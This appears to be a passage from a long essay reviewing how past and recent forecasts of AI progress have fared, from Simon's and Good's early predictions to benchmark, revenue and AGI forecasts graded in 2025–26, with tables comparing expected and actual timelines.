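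The speed-up itself is a cruder sign of whether the loop will run away. If AI models keep improving through 2027 while progress stays at about twice its old rate, the loop is probably too weak to run away. If progress reaches four times its old rate, scepticism about runaway growth will be hard to defend. METR's current interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 2 from 2.5, but a rise to four should be clear.

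There might be little time to act on the answer. In the compounding case above, speed averages four times the old rate over the winter of 2026–27 and the milestone follows within months, so an annual report would come too late. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and warn that outsiders inferring it from indirect signs would be far less reliable than the companies. METR's visit shows that an outside group can gain access to a company, but also that the company can keep the decisive evidence from everyone else.

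Fermi's team predicted a sharp threshold well in 1942. As they stacked layers of graphite and uranium in Chicago, they measured the neutrons after each stage, plotted the results and worked out which layer would make the reaction sustain itself. This worked because the approach was smooth, the physics was known, and nothing happened until they added another layer. AI companies can also measure their progress along the way, but r may fall as researchers use up the easy ideas or rise as AI learns to choose better experiments, and no established theory predicts its next value.

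## How past forecasts of AI have done

Even without an established theory, forecasters can earn trust by having been right before. People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, but these forecasts are often vague. In recent years, researchers have also collected many short-range forecasts whose dates have now passed. These are precise, but most are about test scores and sales rather than human-level AI.

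### Early dates for human-level AI

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original and found the forecast less extravagant than the quotation suggests. Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face work with others. He may not have meant human-level AI in the modern sense, but he wrongly predicted that machines would be technically able to do all this work by 1980.

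Some of the other famous quotations are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article made many other errors, including getting Alan Turing's first name wrong. Minsky did write in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation, and that forecast also failed.

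The mathematician I. J. Good, who first described an intelligence explosion, revised his forecasts repeatedly. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date of the explosion itself. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central date moved from 1979 to 1994, and the expected wait grew from 20 years to 24.

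Ordinary researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent later, according to Muehlhauser. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that almost three quarters of these forecasts could still come true when it was written, but the 50 years ran out in 2022, so now only the last group's could. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual takeover by intelligent machines considered it negligible, and most of the others considered it substantial, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, but they did not have to give a date.

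In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without any superhuman intelligence, although someone could argue that the means to create it existed by then. His wider range remains open until the end of 2030.

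The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and AI has already passed an easy version. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes an experiment in which judges chatted with a person and an AI model at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was which. When researchers told GPT-4.5 to act like a person, judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on his prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which is still open because its rules require two-hour interviews. It is also too early to judge Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity, when he expects AI to transform civilisation. *Technological singularity*, an archived encyclopedia article, gives his date for it as around 2045.

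### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. They used 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39 percent) of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and the waits they had forecast looked much like those in the predictions overall.

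Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive, and that recent forecasts might well share the faults of the failed ones. They also had a theoretical reason to expect experts to do poorly at this. Experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right, but someone predicting human-level AI makes a one-off judgement and may not learn the result in time to improve. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not support the common suspicion that people predict AI just in time to save their own lives.

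Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts later turned out to rest on a spreadsheet mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noted that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used apparently recorded how each person had arrived at a date, such as by intuition or from a model. As a result, five people, including Kurzweil and Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong redid the count with people sorted by field.

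| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a lot, so the finding that expertise makes no difference should be discarded. The cluster still appears in every group except the last, though the samples are small.

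The comparison with failed predictions has a separate problem, because failed predictions will usually look shorter than the full set from which they came. Suppose that in 1990 ten people predicted AI within 10 years and ten others predicted it within 40. By 2012 the first ten predictions had failed and the others could not yet be judged, so every failed prediction was a short one. If failed predictions look the same as all predictions together, recent forecasters must have been predicting AI a different number of years ahead than earlier ones did, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. When AI Impacts directly compared how far ahead forecasts looked, those from before and after 2000 were similar, but all six from before 1980 were shorter than the median of 30 years. The chance of that happening by luck is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 percent.

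Predicting the same number of years each time isn't necessarily a mistake either. The player waiting for a 1 on the 20-sided die was right to give the same answer every time. A person who mechanically answered "twenty years" in 2010 would have named 2030, a date that many well-informed forecasters now take seriously. The cluster suggests that forecasters learned little as the years passed, but it doesn't show that the latest forecasts in the set are wrong.

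Who chooses to publish a date also matters. AI Impacts cleaned the data, cutting it from 95 predictions to 65, and compared those that remained with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, perhaps because people with exciting views are more likely to announce them. Its *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) concluded that public forecasts of AI were probably too early, possibly by decades. But a reader who moved every AI forecast later in 2015 for this reason would have done badly on the forecasts that have come due since.

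### Mathematics, programming and other tests

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2025 it scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities participants had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

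| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One surprise at 9 percent is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, since about one in eleven such events should happen, but four surprises are stronger evidence. If the questions had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes, and the experts' figures a 1 in 500 chance. But a better language model could raise all the scores at once, so the questions were related and the implied chances were probably higher. The chance of all four still can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so it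 was at most 2.3 percent by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6 percent by the experts'.

The Olympiad result also decided a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, records it as a hit for Yudkowsky. He had given gold by 2025 at least a 16 percent chance, and Christiano had given it 8 percent. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but neither man expected the result. It is only modest evidence for Yudkowsky's wider view, because it is a single event that he thought about twice as likely as Christiano did.

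AI researchers have also predicted some milestones too late in AI Impacts' surveys. In 2016 they expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could write passable ones by the end of 2022. In the 2023 survey, reported by Grace and colleagues, they gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website or fine-tune a language model by 2028. Coding agents can probably do both already.

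Forecasters' largest miss may be in research mathematics. According to Todd, the median forecast in the December 2024 survey was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. No one has independently verified the proof, and doing so could take several years, so the forecast can't yet be marked wrong. OpenAI also claims to have solved hundreds of other open problems. Even if only some of those results hold up, 2054 looks far too late for AI's first important contribution to mathematics.

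Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had thought AI might master hard problems with known answers but still struggle to produce new ideas. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict this kind of progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

#### Forecasts for 2025

People who already expected rapid progress forecast AI's test scores more accurately. The website AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters for a survey on AI progress in 2025, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and most of those with AI experience had worked in the field for five years or less. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the scores AI had reached by the end of 2025.

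| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

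The median forecast was almost exact on two tests, too low on two and too high on one, which is impressive given how fast scores were changing. The forecasters had some help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to about 24 percent. Before the announcement, the median FrontierMath forecast was around 30 percent below the final result. Afterwards, it overshot by around 10 percent.

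About a third of the forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. On the five tests, between 70 and 87 percent of the ranges contained it, so these forecasters were fairly well calibrated. But the percentages come from only five outcomes, and if one model had scored much higher, hundreds of people would have been wrong at once.

#### The expert panel

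The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent on the test's hard section in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the panel had forecast, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

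That overstates the size of the surprise. A reader pointed out that this version of the test had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant solving five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved two that no earlier model had. Forecasters should expect large jumps in scores on such a small test.

The same explanation doesn't work for FrontierMath, which has several hundred problems. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent in September 2026. Most panelists also expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to be about three hours at the end of 2026, but an AI model passed that in April.

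### Sales, jobs and public opinion

Forecasters underestimated the AI companies' revenue even more than their models' test scores. In Epoch AI's review, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure would give only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, and only 58 percent of the forecasters' 80 percent confidence intervals contained the true figure.

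Superforecasters also underestimated AI revenue in 2026. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July, according to Todd. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may have been too high.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects have had mixed results. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, but about 0.6 percent did. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, and he thinks they were right. Most expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7 percent.

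Some individuals predicted job losses far too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Between 2014 and 2023 the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17 percent, according to figures collected by AI Forecast Ledger. The site counts Hinton's forecast as a miss because radiologists kept their jobs. But his claim was about ability, and a hospital might still need radiologists after software could read scans better than they did.

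### Forecasters who grade themselves

Many published assessments of AI forecasts come from people with an interest in the result. The AI Futures Project, for example, has graded the predictions in its own AI 2027 scenario and found that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, according to Todd. If that pace continued, an event the scenario puts at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. Actual revenue was higher than in the scenario, where the leading company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

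This is a good record for such a detailed scenario, especially one that many readers considered absurdly fast. But the percentage depends on judgments about which predictions to include and how to weigh a test score against a political event. The period covered also ends before AI takes over research in the scenario, so it provides little evidence about the intelligence explosion that follows.

Todd also graded himself, fairly harshly, and found that three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges and the other two were much too slow. Epoch AI wrote its review with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, whose staff had a stake in how views like theirs performed. All three published the figures, so outsiders can check them. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reaches much the same conclusion, that the group was about right on tests, too low on revenue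 and too high on public concern.

A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend heavily on who grades the predictions. Kurzweil reviewed the predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book and counted 86 percent of them as correct. When Armstrong asked volunteers to judge predictions from the same book, they found fewer than half to be true.

Sometimes a company decides the outcome of a forecasting question. In the 2025 survey, forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. They gave 60 percent for hacking, 65 percent for acting autonomously and 30 percent for helping to make biological or other mass-casualty weapons, and all three ratings rose. They gave 40 percent for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category from its rules, so the question could not be resolved.

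#### Company leaders

The people who run AI companies have often predicted advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger lists misses by Elon Musk, who expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, by Dario Amodei, who expected AI to write 90 percent of code by then, and by Sam Altman, who expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. Of the five predictions the site has settled, it counts one as a hit and four as misses. That success rate isn't reliable, because the site is anonymous, uses language models to check its verdicts and deliberately picks the loudest predictions. Altman's prediction is also hard to grade, because some companies did use AI agents in 2025 and he didn't say how many would count.

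Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done well. This correction is useful for short forecasts from the past two years, but it shouldn't be applied to longer ones. Even tripling Simon's ten-year forecast for computer chess would have given a date ten years too early.

Predicting what companies will say about AGI is easier than predicting when it will exist. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a 2025 forecast by the journalist Kevin Roose that one or more companies would claim AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Regardless of what GPT-6 Astra could do, this forecast arguably came true in September 2026, when OpenAI's president welcomed people to "the AGI era".

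### Too slow on ability, too fast on effects?

These results suggest that forecasters tend to underestimate how fast AI's capabilities improve, while their forecasts of how fast it changes the economy are about right or too fast. Epoch AI cites a similar remark by Dwarkesh Patel, that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict but useful as fast as people with long timelines predict.

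AI improved on tests faster than forecasters expected in the tournament, the expert panel and the surveys of AI researchers, but the median forecast in the 2025 survey was about right. The pattern also depends partly on which tests people choose. Forecasters tend to pick tests that AI still does badly on but seems likely to get better at, and companies then train their models to do well on them. A sample of abilities that nobody was trying to improve would probably show slower progress.

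Revenue contradicts the second half, because it is an economic effect that nearly everyone underestimated, including people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years. A better distinction may be how many other people have to change what they do. An AI company can sell a better model to willing customers fairly quickly, but it can't make hospitals reorganise or voters worry. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow economic effects for the same reason.

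The tournament's climate questions fit this explanation, because the same people who underestimated the speed of AI progress greatly overestimated the progress of technologies that required new factories and large investments. Experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 320,000, but they removed about 10,000.

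Accurate forecasts of GDP and employment are also weak evidence of skill, because these measures usually change slowly and someone who always predicts little change will usually be right. In the tournament, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The combined forecast did better than most individuals, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. Neither rule would have predicted a sudden change in the economy, the kind of event people most want to foresee.

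### What next year's accuracy says about AGI

People who expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) soon have so far been no better at predicting the next year than people who expect it later. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored −0.014 on average, and people who expected it later scored 0.059, where higher is better. That gap is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39 percent of the time.

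Similarly, tournament participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

This doesn't mean that both sides are equally right about AGI, because a one-year forecast is a weak test of their disagreement. Suppose one group expects a FrontierMath score of 45 percent and the other expects 35, each with a typical error of 15 points. The actual score was 40.7. It was slightly closer to the first forecast, and the ratio of the two probabilities is

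exp[(5.7² − 4.3²) / (2 × 15²)] = 1.03

Someone who had thought the two groups equally credible should now give the first a 51 percent chance of being right. Even if one group's expectations were exactly correct, it would take about ten unrelated questions like this one to make the odds ten to one in its favour. AI models tend to improve on many tests together, so five scores from the same year are much weaker evidence than the answers to five unrelated questions.

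People can also agree about how AI will score on benchmarks and still have different timelines. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil have disagreed for years about when AGI will arrive, largely because Erdil doubts that high scores mean AI is close to automating most work. Both could forecast every benchmark correctly without settling that disagreement. Testing their views against each other would require forecasts of outcomes on which they differ, such as how much AI speeds up research or how many remote jobs it takes over.

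The record is evidence against the more extreme views. Anyone who was confident in 2022 that AI would stay far below the best students in mathematics was wrong, as was anyone confident that it would be smarter than every human by the end of 2025. Most forecasts between these extremes could still be right.

### Ten and twenty-five years ahead

AGI forecasts often look further ahead than any of these scored questions, and evidence about such long-range forecasts is scarce in every field. In 2019 Muehlhauser looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found that most of the forecasts were too vague to grade, lacked probabilities or had no baseline for judging their difficulty. He concluded that people can learn little from the existing studies about how well they could forecast that far ahead if they tried seriously.

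In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of well-known futurists and found most of them very inaccurate. He put Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7 percent, far lower than the figures Armstrong's volunteers and Kurzweil himself had reached. The people who did best knew a particular field in depth or made cautious predictions close to the base rate. Luu had to use a lot of judgement in grading vague statements, but his results are a good reason to distrust someone who applies one big idea to every subject.

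The psychologist Philip Tetlock has some of the best data on long-range forecasting. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. He and his colleagues reported in 2023 that the specialists had beaten the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster for borders. Tetlock's earlier work on a broad range of political questions had found that experts' accuracy approached chance after about five years.

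Forecasters can retain some skill ten or even 25 years ahead, but Tetlock chose subjects that favoured it. Countries rarely build nuclear weapons or change their borders, and both happen slowly. Farmer and Lafond also found that forecasts could be useful up to 20 years ahead, for technologies whose costs had been falling steadily. AGI is a single event without precedent, in a field where the rate of progress has changed within the past three years, so forecasts of it will probably be less accurate than those in either study.

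The AI forecasts that can now be checked give a rough idea of how much worse. This table compares how long people expected to wait with how long they actually waited.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Computer becomes chess champion (1957) | 10 years | 40 years |
| Intelligence explosion (1962) | 16 years | at least 64 years |
| AI writes good school essays (2016) | 10 years | about 6 years |
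| AI solves a famous problem in mathematics (2024) | 29 years | under 2 years, if the proof is correct |
| Near-perfect score on FrontierMath (2025) | 5 years | about 1 year |

The first two forecasts were too early and the last three too late, so no single correction would have improved them all. Three of the five were wrong by a factor of roughly four or five, and another by far more if the Navier–Stokes proof is correct. These are well-known surprises rather than a random sample, so typical errors are probably smaller. But a factor of four either way is a sensible allowance for a milestone as unusual as AGI. With that allowance, a forecast of ten years becomes a range of two and a half to 40 years, and a forecast of 25 years becomes about six to 100. Ord's 80 percent interval, from three to 100 years around a median of 12, is at least that wide.

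A better test will come in 2030, when the tournament's next group of questions is due, eight years after people answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. Experts put the chance at 9 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent.
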